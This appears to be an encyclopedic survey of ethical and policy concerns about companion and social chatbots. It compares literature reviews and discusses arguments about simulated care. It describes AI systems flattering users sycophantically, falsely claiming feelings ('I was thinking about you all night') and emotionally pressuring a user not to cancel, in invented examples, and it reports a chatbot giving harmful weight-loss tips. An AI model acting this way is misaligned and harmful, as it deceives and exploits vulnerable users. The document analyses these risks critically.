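# Policy and ethical concerns about socially interactive conversational AI agents

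## What socially interactive agents are and what people worry about

A socially interactive agent is a conversational AI system that people talk with as they would with a friend, confidant, partner or coach. Companies sell some of these systems for that purpose, while others are general-purpose chatbots that people have come to use for company. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in response to prompts. Researchers and lawmakers worry chiefly that these agents may manipulate people, make them dependent, expose their private lives, or deceive them about what they are talking to.

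The term "socially interactive agents" is older than LLMs, and researchers first used it more broadly. *Prof. Birgit Lugrin's Handbook on Socially Interactive Agents* (2021), a University of Würzburg notice about the field's handbook, also applies it to animated characters and social robots that can perceive people and express attitudes or emotions. The recent ethical debate has centred on software that converses in text or speech, usually without a body. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) call this "companion AI" and include any agent that people use, or that companies market, as a friend or emotional support, even if its makers didn't set out to build a companion. Their paper is a scoping review, which maps the literature on a question without pooling the results into one estimate.

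### Three types of system

A companion app is a product built mainly for a continuing personal relationship with an AI character. Replika, from the company Luka, is a much-studied example. Users can give the character an avatar and a voice and choose a relationship mode, such as friend or partner. The app keeps a memory of what they tell it.

A general assistant is an all-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that some people also use for company or emotional support.

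A therapeutic chatbot delivers a structured health or mental-health programme. Woebot held brief daily conversations with mood check-ins and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. It ran on written rules, and its maker announced that it would retire the app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Newer therapeutic chatbots generate their replies. *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (Hughes, 2026) describes one of them, Therabot, a project of the Dartmouth psychiatrist Michael Heinz.

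The categories of conversational agent overlap. Snapchat's My AI is an assistant, but it sits in a list of chats with friends. And as Li and colleagues point out, a person may start with practical questions and gradually begin to confide, so a product sold as an assistant becomes something close to a therapist for a few of its users. *All too human?*, Shevlin's overview of the risks of what he calls Social AI, limits the term to systems whose main purpose is to meet social needs. He left out ChatGPT because OpenAI had neither built nor marketed it as a companion, and because it could not retain enough of a long dialogue to sustain a relationship. OpenAI has since added memory, so only the first reason still has much force. Shevlin calls the social use of systems outside his definition "indirect", and he warns that rules written for companion products may miss it.

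Findings about one type of agent don't necessarily apply to another. Therapeutic chatbots have the best trial results, which show short-term relief of symptoms, but we can infer little from those results about open-ended conversation with a character designed to be someone's girlfriend.

### From ELIZA to the LLM chatbot

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the first famous conversational program, ELIZA, at MIT between 1964 and 1966. It picked out patterns in a typed sentence and used them to form a reply, often a question. Students nonetheless found it easy to talk to, and some told it quite personal things, so people will evidently confide in a machine even when it is not very capable.

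Progress over the next decades was slow. Chatbots followed scripts, and much of the interest in them was theoretical, as in the Loebner Prize, a contest launched in 1990 in which judges tried to tell programs from people. Companion chatbots became widely used in the 2010s with Microsoft's XiaoIce, which was designed to be emotionally skilled as well as good at tasks. Its designers measured success partly by the number of conversational turns per session. Its developers reported more than 660 million users since launch, a figure Li and colleagues repeat. Replika appeared in the same decade and had passed 10 million registered users by the time Shevlin wrote.

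The transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, made LLMs possible, and LLMs let chatbots converse without scripts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. The number of distinct people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that an earlier OpenAI study acknowledged possible double counting of people with several accounts or devices. Google also claims more than a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* reports that 63 percent of people talk to it out loud. All these users could treat a chatbot as a companion, but the totals include use for homework, coding and recipes and don't measure how many people do so.

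### What makes an agent feel social

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human qualities, such as feelings, beliefs or intentions, to something that is not human. A human-like cue is any perceivable feature that invites it. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, list first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I understand" and "I feel", names, voices, avatars and emojis. The distinction is useful because a cue is part of the product, so a designer can change it or a regulator can forbid it, whereas anthropomorphism happens in the user. According to the psychological account cited most in the ethics literature, people anthropomorphise for three reasons: knowledge about humans comes to mind most easily, treating a thing as a person helps to predict it, and people want company.

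In an invented example, Dana uses a companion app and has named its character Sam. One evening she types, "Didn't get it." The app replies at once, "Oh no, the museum job? I feel awful for you. And after your sister spent all weekend helping you practise! Honestly, they didn't deserve you." Five features of the system contributed to that reply.

The first is fluent dialogue. An LLM learns from its training text which words tend to follow which, in every register of written language, so it can continue almost any conversation. Dana's message has three words and never mentions a job. A script would have had little to match, but the model produces an apt reply in her own casual tone. This fluency is enough to pass for human, at least briefly. Li and colleagues cite a preregistered experiment in which judges mistook GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed on how to behave, for the human in 73% of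 conversations. They read this as evidence of first impressions only. Such tests last minutes, while companionship can last months. Judges are also trying to detect the machine, whereas a lonely user may be hoping for comfort.

Developers next train the LLM on human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same message and mark the one they like better. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer adjusts the LLM so that its replies score well with that model. People tend to like warmth and being told they are right, so this training can strengthen both supportive language and deference. The extreme result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. "They didn't deserve you" is a small instance, because nothing Dana has typed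 supports that verdict on the museum.

Sam's character comes from a persona, a description that the company or Dana herself writes, with a name, a temperament and perhaps a backstory. The app inserts this description, hidden from view, before the conversation, and the model continues the text in that voice. This is why Sam says "I feel awful for you." With a different description, the same model would have responded as a brisk careers adviser.

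The app also gives the model memory across sessions. An LLM by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the app saves notes or old messages and inserts the relevant ones into the text the model receives. Here it has inserted two, one about the museum and one about the sister, which turn a generic condolence into something that normally only a person following Dana's life would say.

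Last, the reply mirrors emotion by opening with about as much dismay as Dana would expect from a friend, before it gives any facts. Developers can train or instruct a model to name the user's feeling, reflect it back and validate it. This is kind when a user is disappointed, but it could be dangerous when a user is in despair. Li and colleagues see a risk that a system tuned for rapport in the moment may reinforce a harmful state of mind.

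People respond to these agents differently, depending partly on what they want. Someone seeking comfort may read care into an ambiguous phrase, while someone who needs a cover letter may not notice the agent's warmth. Shevlin distinguishes sincere anthropomorphism from the "ironic" kind, in which users knowingly pretend, as people do when absorbed in a novel or a game. He argues that some of the risks recede if users are only pretending, but he doubts that they are. When Replika suspended erotic roleplay in early 2023, one user said the company had taken away a best friend, and others spoke of bereavement. Shevlin grants that attitudes run along a continuum and that the data are sparse. Distressed users are also the most likely to be quoted. Still, it is hard to read their complaints as pretense.

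Psychologists have long called a one-sided bond, such as a viewer's attachment to a television host, a parasocial relationship. The term fits agents imperfectly because Sam, unlike the host, replies. But the caring is still one-sided, on the usual view that current systems feel nothing.

### Four concerns, and how one feature raises them all

Deception means causing or sustaining a false belief, in this context usually about what the agent is, feels or can do. Manipulation means influencing someone by exploiting their weaknesses or emotions rather than by giving reasons. Philosophers disagree about how to define both terms, including whether either requires an intention.

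Emotional dependence means relying on an agent for comfort or judgment in a way that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. The term does not imply a diagnosis of addiction, and daily use alone does not qualify. Overreliance is broader and means accepting or depending on an agent more than its reliability or role warrants. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong tax advice has over-relied on it, even if they feel no attachment to it. A privacy harm occurs when a company or a third party collects, exposes or uses what a person has disclosed in ways the person did not expect or agree to.

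An agent's memory can raise concerns about privacy, deception, manipulation and dependence. The notes on Dana's failed application and her family sit on a company's servers, where staff might read them, thieves might steal them or the company might use them for marketing. Dana shared these details as she would with a friend. Ferrario and colleagues report that several of the works they review argue that cues of warmth and intimacy draw out more disclosure and create an illusion of safety. Suppose the app sends her a message the next morning that says, "I was thinking about you all night." It wasn't, so if Dana believes the message, the app has deceived her. If she then tries to cancel her subscription and the app replies that she shouldn't be alone after the week she has had, it is manipulating her by using a weakness it has stored to keep her as a customer. Dana may also come to depend on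 Sam without any deceptive or manipulative messages, because its record of her life grows each week, a new confidant would have to start from nothing, and her sister is sometimes busy.

These concerns need different remedies. A notice that Sam is an AI might correct a false belief, but it would not protect the data on the servers. Strict data security would not address the appeal to Dana's loneliness. Wiping the memory after every session would reduce all four concerns, but it would also remove much of what users value, since they feel recognised partly because the agent seems to remember them.

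### When an ethical concern becomes a policy concern

An ethical concern is a reason to think that something is wrong or harmful. It becomes a policy concern when authors or lawmakers treat the possible harm as a reason for rules, oversight or duties on providers. If Dana feels foolish for confiding in software, that may be a matter for her alone. The case for intervention is stronger when the harm follows from how the product makes money. Ferrario and colleagues describe how human-like design can help a company meet its engagement and retention targets while harming users and institutions. Such a company has little commercial reason to fix the problem unprompted. The case for intervention is also stronger for children, who are less able to judge what the agent is or to consent to the data it collects.

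In the United States, several of these concerns have reached lawmakers. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, brought chatbots and mental health to legislators' attention in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight*, noting that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported having asked a chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025. States had already acted, with twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states by late October, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). But a law is poor evidence that a harm is common, because legislators can reasonably act on a handful of grave cases or on a risk that nobody has yet measured.

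### What each kind of evidence can establish

Some people claim that companion apps make lonely people dependent. We can use conceptual argument to settle what this claim means, such as whether someone who talks to Sam every night and is happier for it counts as dependent, but not to find out whether there are many such people.

Researchers can test whether an agent affects people by randomly assigning some to use it and others to do something else. If the groups then diverge, the agent is the likely reason. Without random assignment, heavy use and loneliness may go together just because lonely people seek out the app. However, experiments tend to be short, and volunteers following instructions may not behave like people who became attached to a character on their own.

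Records of real conversations show what agents and users write to each other and how often, but only within the records researchers could obtain. People who donate or post their chats may not be typical users. In product audits, testers open accounts, try out the safeguards, read the privacy policy and trace where the data go. An audit can establish that an app pleads with users who say goodbye, or that it lets a child use it, but not how this affects anyone.

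Testimony from interviews, surveys and lawsuits is the best source on people's experiences, such as what it was like to love a chatbot like Sam or to lose a son who did. It is weaker evidence of what caused those experiences, because people often misjudge why they feel as they do, and a court complaint is one party's account. Legal texts establish what a provider must do and who can enforce it, but whether those duties work is an empirical question.

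Providers keep changing their agents' models, instructions and memory features, so any empirical study, however careful, may describe a product that no longer exists within months.

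## How literature reviews find, name and count the concerns

Most lists of what might go wrong with socially interactive agents come from literature reviews. Reviewers choose search terms, run them through databases of papers, discard whatever doesn't fit and sort the rest into categories. Some also publish the percentage of papers that mention each category. These steps affect which concerns appear and how large they look, so this section follows one review from start to finish before comparing it with others.

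### From 910 records to 22 studies

Ferrario and colleagues make a good example because they published their exact search strings. On 9 October 2025 they searched five databases of academic papers and three preprint repositories, where researchers post papers that may not have been through peer review. Their search string had four blocks, and a paper had to match all of them:

- Anthropomorphism: any word beginning with "anthropomorph", "personif" or "humaniz", or the phrases "social attribution" or "intentional stance". The last is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs.
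- Technology: "chatbot", "conversational agent", "dialog system", "conversational AI" or "AI assistant".
- Ethics: any of seventeen terms, including "moral", "trust", "agency", "risk", "harm" and "benefit".
- Time: a publication year after 2020.

The ethics block of the search includes terms for benefits as well as harms, but it leaves out "deception" and "manipulation". Ferrario and colleagues wanted such categories to emerge from the papers rather than from their search terms.

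The search string also omits the phrase "large language model", even though the review concerns agents that run on such models. In a pilot search, the reviewers had required papers to contain that phrase, "generative AI" or the name of a model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, in addition to a word such as "chatbot". This requirement cut the hits from 378 to 60 in Scopus, a large general database, and from 288 to 47 in Web of Science. The Scopus search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, where many ethicists, especially philosophers, don't name a model. For example, an abstract that asks whether a chatbot can be a friend may not mention GPT-4. Many of the excluded papers were probably irrelevant, but the reviewers preferred to read them before ruling them out.

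Two of the repositories, SSRN and PhilArchive, don't accept long search strings, so the reviewers couldn't search them as carefully as the others. On SSRN they required both "large language model" and "conversation", the same kind of requirement that had caused the problems in the pilot. They found 41 records on these two sites combined, compared with 706 on Scopus and Web of Science. Philosophers post their work on PhilArchive, so the search was crudest in the discipline that writes most about deception and friendship.

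The total came to 910 records, or 619 without duplicates. A record then had to pass three gates:

- Gate A: it concerns a conversational agent of the LLM era.
- Gate B: anthropomorphism is central to the paper and not a side variable.
- Gate C: the paper contains explicit ethical analysis.

A customer survey that measured human-likeness among a dozen other things would fail at gate B. A marketing experiment on whether giving a chatbot a first name increases shoe sales might pass gate B but would fail at gate C. The reviewers had 133 papers left after reading titles and abstracts, and 22 after reading the full texts. They also excluded editorials, commentaries, book chapters and other reviews, which they acknowledge may under-represent risks discussed mainly in commentaries.

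Two reviewers judged the full texts independently. They agreed 92.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each reject most papers will often agree by chance. The two published figures imply that chance agreement was about 69% here, so the reviewers achieved roughly three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance. This is respectable, but it covers only decisions about which papers belonged in the review. The first author sorted the contents of the 22 papers into ethical categories and the second author checked the work, but they give no measure of whether two people working separately would have arrived at the same categories.

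Of the 22 papers in the final set, 17 date from 2025 and only six report empirical work. Two of the reviewers, Andrea Ferrario and Alessandro Facchini, co-wrote one of the papers.

### Four layers of concern

Ferrario and colleagues extracted individual claims from the papers, gave each a short code and grouped the codes into themes. For instance, Takuya Maeda and Anabel Quan-Haase argued in a 2024 paper that chatbot features that simulate reciprocity encourage users to project a stable social role onto the system. The reviewers coded this claim as "parasocial role framing" and filed it under relational and social-role attributions. The finished scheme has four layers.

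The top layer consists of five ethical issues, which are the things at stake. The first, autonomy and epistemic agency, concerns a person's ability to make decisions and form beliefs without unwarranted reliance on the agent. Dignity and respect covers relationships that compromise a person's self-respect, as well as "deadbots", which imitate people who have died. Justice and inclusion covers designs that reproduce stereotypes or disadvantage some groups, including neurodivergent users. The fourth issue is privacy, and the fifth is accountability and duty of care, which becomes difficult when a chatbot plays a role such as therapist and nobody is clearly responsible for the advice.

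Three pathways come next, and they differ in what the user attributes to the agent. Users may treat it as an expert or authority, believe that it cares about and understands them, or give it a social role such as friend or partner. Dana is on the first pathway if she asks Sam, her companion app's character, about a rash, and on the second if she feels that Sam is worried about it.

The third layer contains three mechanisms by which these attributions cause harm. In epistemic miscalibration, the user forms false beliefs, overrates the agent's expertise or accepts misinformation. In affect-based influence, simulated care changes the user's behaviour, perhaps by leading her to disclose more or be less cautious. In misplaced social-role attribution, the user applies the norms of a human role to an agent that can't fulfil it, for example by expecting loyalty. This last mechanism is hard to distinguish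 from the third pathway, and the scheme would lose little by merging them.

Finally, the reviewers list outcomes for individuals and society. Those for individuals include overreliance, misplaced trust or distrust, delays in seeking help, emotional dependence and sharing more data. Those for society include gendered stereotypes, harassment, the dehumanisation of some groups and weaker ties between people. The reviewers also set out to cover organisations, but they list no outcomes at that level.

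The layers separate concerns that are usually listed together. Privacy is one of the issues at stake, deception and manipulation are forms of affect-based influence, and dependence is an outcome. Asking whether deception is a bigger concern than dependence makes little sense under this scheme, because deception may lead to dependence. For example, Dana believes that Sam misses her, so she stops making plans for the evening. A flat list would count the two concerns separately and omit the connection. But few of the 22 papers tested such a chain, so the arrows in the scheme are hypotheses based on what people have argued.

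### Grading the support for a claim

Li and colleagues searched more widely, for sources from 2016 to mid-January 2026. They found 1,635 records in databases and repositories and another 125 through websites and reference lists. They removed 480 duplicates, read 240 reports in full and kept 58. Their sources include policy documents, as well as system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model and what they found.

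Unlike Ferrario and colleagues, they searched for some of the concerns by name, using terms such as "dependency", "problematic use", "privacy" and "minors". Reviewers who search for "dependency" will find papers about it, so we learn little from seeing it among their results. But Ferrario and colleagues' search would miss a study of people who can't stop using a companion app if its abstract lacked a word like "anthropomorphism".

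Li and colleagues didn't count mentions. They gave each claim one of four grades:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stronger empirical support | Several peer-reviewed studies, randomised trials or pooled analyses that directly address the claim |
| Moderate support | Consistent qualitative, longitudinal or experimental evidence, with limitations |
| Preliminary support | A single study, a preprint or indirect evidence |
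| Proposed or normative | The reviewers' own synthesis, or a recommendation that still needs testing |

Li and colleagues also kept the types of system apart, so that a good trial of a therapeutic chatbot couldn't raise the grade of a claim about companion apps. They separated observed risks from those they call precautionary. Emotional reliance among some heavy users counts as observed because researchers have measured it. Charging users for a character's affection counts as precautionary because they infer the risk from how these companies make money and from research on "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend.

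Grading the evidence is more useful to a policymaker than a list of concerns, but the grades depend on judgment, and another team could reach different ones using the same definitions. Li and colleagues describe the evidence for short-term symptom relief from therapeutic chatbots as "stronger" in one part of the paper, but in their discussion they have only "moderate confidence" in it because the trials vary so much. They did not formally assess bias in the individual studies.

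### Counting articles

The percentages come mostly from reviews in mental health. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 101 articles about conversational AI in the role of a therapist. They searched seven databases in September 2024 and found 1,510 records after removing duplicates, of which 35 qualified. The other 66 articles, nearly two-thirds of the total, came from exploratory searches and reference lists, and many were presumably found because another article had cited them.

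The reviewers counted a concern as a theme if it appeared in more than two articles, and they identified ten themes. The most common was privacy and confidentiality, which appeared in 62 of the 101 articles (61.4%), followed by safety and harm in 52 (51.5%). Anthropomorphisation and deception, which the reviewers treated as one theme, appeared in 24 (23.8%), and autonomy in 12 (11.9%).

Dependence and manipulation don't have their own themes. The reviewers discuss dependence mostly under safety and harm, as a result of the chatbot's constant availability, and cite nine articles that raise it or the isolation it may bring. They split manipulation between autonomy, which covers the worry that a chatbot could abuse its authority to sell things, and safety, which covers the worry that it could coerce people into doing what they shouldn't. Readers can't work out from the published percentages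 how many of the 101 articles discuss manipulation.

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, looked for harm in everyday use as well as in treatment. They began with 3,137 articles, kept 119 and put each into exactly one group:

| Group | Papers |
|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on AI | 36 |
| General conceptual work | 32 |
| Risks of using chatbots for mental-health support | 29 |
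| Cognitive overreliance | 15 |
| Possible links with delusions or psychosis | 7 |

They counted mentions of specific harms only in the 32 conceptual papers, where they found 22 types. Nine papers mentioned addiction and emotional dependence, nine mentioned the danger to people with severe conditions, and five mentioned manipulation and deception, which they counted as a single category. They also rated every paper by its level of evidence, and all 32 of these were rated "conceptual". Their results show that dependence is a frequent worry in general overviews and also the subject of the largest body of dedicated papers, many of which contain data. For manipulation, they report only how many of the general overviews mention it.

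For *Parasocial relationships with artificial intelligence (AI)*, Hung, Lee and colleagues (2026) included only empirical work, 39 records in all. They identified five risks: commercial persuasion, displacement of human relationships, emotional dependence, loss of privacy and exploitation of data, and compulsive use. They also listed five benefits, including emotional support, enjoyment, personal development and a sense of belonging. Deception isn't among the risks, perhaps because it is largely a conceptual question. An experimenter can measure whether someone believes that a chatbot cares, but whether the company has deceived that person depends on how deception is defined.

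Hung and colleagues found no consistent definition or measure of parasocial relationships with AI, and Liu concludes in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* that researchers tend to misconstrue the concept. Two studies of "parasocial attachment" may therefore be measuring different things, even if a review counts them together.

These concerns were less prominent in the first large map of the ethics of generative AI. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) identified 378 issues in 179 documents, grouped them into 19 clusters and ranked the clusters by how often they came up. Fairness was first by a wide margin, followed by safety, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and privacy. "Interaction risks" came sixth. This single cluster covered anthropomorphism, manipulation, effects on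 mental well-being and the replacement of human conversation, though two years later reviewers were devoting whole papers to each of these concerns.

### Matching the categories

The table below lists the closest matching concerns from five of these reviews side by side. Where the reviewers counted the articles that mention a concern, the table gives the number.

| Concern | Ferrario and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues | Diel and colleagues | Hung and colleagues |
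|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Part of affect-based influence (mechanism) | No category | Anthropomorphisation and deception (24 of 101) | Manipulation and deception (5 of 32) | No category |
| Manipulation | Part of affect-based influence (mechanism) | Affective manipulation | Split between autonomy and safety | Manipulation and deception (5 of 32) | Commercial persuasion and consumer influence |
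| Emotional dependence | Outcome for individuals | Dependency-like use | Mainly within safety and harm | Addiction and emotional dependence (9 of 32) | Emotional dependence, with compulsive use listed separately |
| Privacy | Ethical issue at stake | Privacy harms | Privacy and confidentiality (62 of 101) | Among governance and structural risks | Privacy and data exploitation |
| Loss of human contact | Outcome for society | Displacement of human interaction | Within safety and harm | Within emotional dependence | Displacement of human relationships |
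| Sycophancy | No category | Sycophancy and maladaptive validation | No category | Among safety failures | No category |

Reviews may use the same label for different concerns. All of them have a category for privacy, but the main concern in Hagendorff's sources was that a model might leak personal information, some of it from its training data. Many of the mental-health articles raised the concern that the law doesn't bind a chatbot to confidentiality as it binds a doctor. The papers that Ferrario and colleagues cite on privacy argue that a warm manner leads people to reveal secrets. A company could prevent leaks from the model without solving the other two problems.

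Definitions of dependence also vary. Diel and colleagues group it with addiction, Hung and colleagues separate the two, and Li and colleagues use the term "dependency-like use". These differences would change any total. Diel and colleagues' definition would include someone who talks to an agent for four hours a night out of habit, without strong feeling. Hung and colleagues' would put that person under compulsive use, and Li and colleagues' would include them only if the habit displaced human support or impaired their autonomy.

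Concerns can also compound one another, which a table that lists them in separate rows can't show. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks and remedies, treats emotional dependence and affective manipulation as separate risks, but it also argues that dependence may make an unsafe reply more harmful, since people may give more weight to advice from a trusted confidant than from an impersonal tool.

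### One message under three schemes

Suppose Dana hasn't opened her companion app for two days, and Sam, her AI companion, messages her, "I missed you. What upset you today?" A researcher quotes the message in a paper and calls it worrying. Anyone reviewing the literature must then decide how to categorize the paper.

Ferrario and colleagues' scheme would give the message an entry in every layer, starting with what it invites Dana to believe. "I missed you" suggests that Sam cares about her, which puts it on the care and empathy pathway. A partner might also say this, so the relational pathway may apply too. The mechanism is affect-based influence if the show of feeling gets her to reveal more than she otherwise would. Dignity and privacy are at stake, and the likely outcomes are more data for the company and perhaps dependence.

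Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues would file the first sentence under anthropomorphisation and deception. That theme covers both, so they wouldn't have to decide whether Dana was actually deceived. The paper would also count towards privacy if it is about what happens to her answer, and towards empathy and humanness if the objection is that Sam's concern is only simulated. It would count towards safety if the fear is that she will come to need these messages, and towards autonomy if the company is using them to sell her something. An article can belong to several themes, so these seven words could add one to each of up to five totals.

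Li and colleagues would not yet count most of the message as a risk. They treat human-like cues and open-ended questions as mechanisms that make an agent feel social, which can comfort people as well as harm them. The message becomes affective manipulation only if it exploits Dana's vulnerability to steer her choices, keep her as a customer or extract disclosures. The wording alone can't establish that, but it would help to know whether the company sends such messages to everyone or only to users who are drifting away. Dependency-like use means persistent reliance, so it can't be coded from one message. Their scheme has no category for deception, although that is the most obvious complaint about a program that says it missed someone.

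The codings differ because the reviewers built their schemes to answer different questions, not because any of them made a mistake. The questions were how harm might come about, which topics ethicists of mental health discuss, and which claims have evidence behind them. Counts of "deception" therefore can't be added across the three reviews: one codes it as a mechanism, one as half of a theme, and one doesn't code it at all.

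### What a count of mentions measures

The number of articles that raise a concern measures how much attention it gets, not how important it is. Hagendorff encourages readers to confuse the two when he ranks his clusters by how often they appear in the literature but introduces them "in descending order of importance". Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found more articles on the jobs of healthcare workers (16) than on patients' autonomy (12), but they don't claim that jobs matter more. Autonomy's count was low partly because they kept that theme for whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and they say that autonomy is also involved in privacy, transparency and deception.

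The count also treats a passing remark and a whole article as equal. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues, to their credit, recorded how many articles mentioned a theme only briefly, which makes it possible to subtract them:

| Theme | All articles | Brief mentions | Remainder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Privacy and confidentiality | 62 | 25 | 37 |
| Safety and harm | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Justice | 41 | 12 | 29 |
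| Effectiveness | 38 | 7 | 31 |
| Responsibility and accountability | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| Empathy and humanness | 29 | 1 | 28 |
| Explicability, transparency and trust | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| Anthropomorphisation and deception | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Autonomy | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Privacy loses first place by a wide margin, apparently because people feel obliged to mention it whether or not they have anything to add. The zero for safety calls for some caution, because the reviewers counted every article that named a specific type of harm as a fuller discussion, a fairly easy test to pass. Still, deception now ties with responsibility, and empathy nearly catches up with justice, so the published ranking is not robust.

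Broad categories of concern appear in more studies than narrow ones. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies in mental healthcare, reports "ethical and regulatory concerns" in 96% of them. Within that category, data privacy appears in 52% of the studies and algorithmic bias in 44%. The review's headline figure could therefore be 96% or 52%, depending on how broadly the reviewers defined a concern. The privacy figure is close to the 61.4% in the larger review, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because both teams searched the literature on mental health, where confidentiality is a familiar professional duty.

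How a review ranks concerns probably depends most on the field its papers come from, and the top concern may simply be the one closest to the search terms. Hagendorff searched the ethics of generative AI as a whole, including image generators, and fairness ranked first. In the articles about AI therapists, suicide and crisis response were the most common safety topic. Ferrario and colleagues included only papers about anthropomorphism, and found concerns about false beliefs, simulated care and misplaced trust.

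Mentions of a concern aren't independent of one another. Of the 101 articles on AI therapists, 22 were reviews, so one argument could count once in the original article and again in each review that repeated it. A single incident can also be counted repeatedly. The US National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot Tessa offline after it gave harmful weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders. If ten articles retell the story, they add ten mentions of harm caused by one chatbot. Ferrario and colleagues avoided some of this duplication by excluding other reviews.

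Only about a tenth of the articles in the review by Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues report empirical research (the review gives the number as 11 in one place and 10 in another). Most of the rest are reviews, commentaries, book chapters and miscellaneous pieces. Such writing can identify harms that nobody has studied yet, and its arguments can be good without empirical data. But the number of papers that raise a concern, such as a breach of privacy, doesn't show how often the harm occurs. If the papers share a mistaken assumption, perhaps about how chatbots stored data in 2019, the count will include the same error many times.

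Agreement between reviews that use different methods is more informative than a high score in one review. Emotional dependence appears in some form in all five columns of the table above, including those for Hung and colleagues, who accepted only empirical papers, and Ferrario and colleagues, who never searched for it by name. This suggests that the concern isn't an artefact of one search, but it isn't evidence of how many users become dependent or how badly dependence affects them.

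Counting papers, however many, cannot show how common a problem is among users. The "nine of 32" in the review by Diel and colleagues is a proportion of papers. The review also cites a proportion of users, OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. That estimate comes from the company's own classifiers and does not show whether the chatbot made anyone's distress better or worse.

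## Conceptual arguments about deception, manipulation and artificial relationships

Two charges in these reviews, that artificial companions deceive people and that they manipulate them, rest largely on argument. The charges are separate, so a critic who fails to establish deception may still have a good case that companions manipulate people.

### The argument that simulated care deceives

A much-discussed version of the deception argument concerns a robot dog. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, considered proposals to comfort lonely older people with robot pets such as Sony's AIBO, which wagged its tail and displayed six "emotions". His argument against them has five steps:

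1. The robot feels nothing. It imitates emotions and will do no more than that for the foreseeable future.
2. Companionship needs someone on the other side. Dana can share an experience with a companion only if the companion has the experience too.
3. People get the main benefits only by mistaking the robot for something that returns their affection. If they say they know better but love it as they would a real dog, they must hold the false belief subconsciously.
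4. People owe it to themselves to see the world accurately. This duty is weak, and some self-deception may even be good, but it applies when a mistake leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
5. A designer who intends people to make this mistake, or can foresee that they will, does them a wrong.

On this view, the owner of the robot is merely foolish, while the manufacturer acts unethically. Sparrow supports the argument with a version of the "experience machine" thought experiment, in which we could connect our grandparents to a virtual world of dances and skiing trips while they lay in a drab nursing home room. He expects most people to find this unacceptable, even if the grandparents knew the truth and preferred the machine. He does not object to robots that people enjoy as toys.

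The argument applies easily to Sam, and an LLM makes the mistake in step 3 more tempting because, unlike AIBO, it can tell users that it missed them. Sparrow concedes that the argument would fail if a machine ever had a real inner life. Shevlin thinks it highly unlikely that existing systems are conscious, but he calls the basis for such judgments fragile because scientists don't agree on what consciousness requires. Step 1 is therefore plausible for now but may not stay so.

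Step 3 is the weakest because it treats a strong feeling as proof of a hidden belief. Whatever Dana tells us about Sam, Sparrow can answer that she subconsciously believes something else, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against that.

### Make-believe, and its limits

People cry over characters in novels without believing that anyone has died. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* answers Sparrow by drawing on philosophers' attempts to explain this "paradox of fictional emotions". If grief for a fictional character requires no false belief, affection for Sam may not either. Shevlin also thinks it may be too hasty to call all such systems deceptive. In *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) list several innocent reasons for treating a chatbot as a person, including politeness, playfulness and immersion in a story.

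This reply works better as a defense of what the character says than of what the company says. A novelist can write that the narrator wept, but the publisher can't sell the novel as a memoir. Sparrow quotes promotional copy that described AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and Replika has offered users an "AI companion who cares". Customers see these claims in advertisements, before they have agreed to pretend anything.

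The reply also assumes that people who know they are dealing with a machine will treat it as one, and often they don't. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human? Mapping and Mitigating the Risks from Anthropomorphic AI*, describe experiments from 1994 in which participants were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, despite knowing that they were machines. Later researchers qualified this finding, suggesting that people adjust how socially they behave to a device's human-like cues rather than applying one social script to every device. If so, designers have considerable control over how people respond. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, likewise questions the assumption that people will see a robot as a tool as long as its design is transparent.

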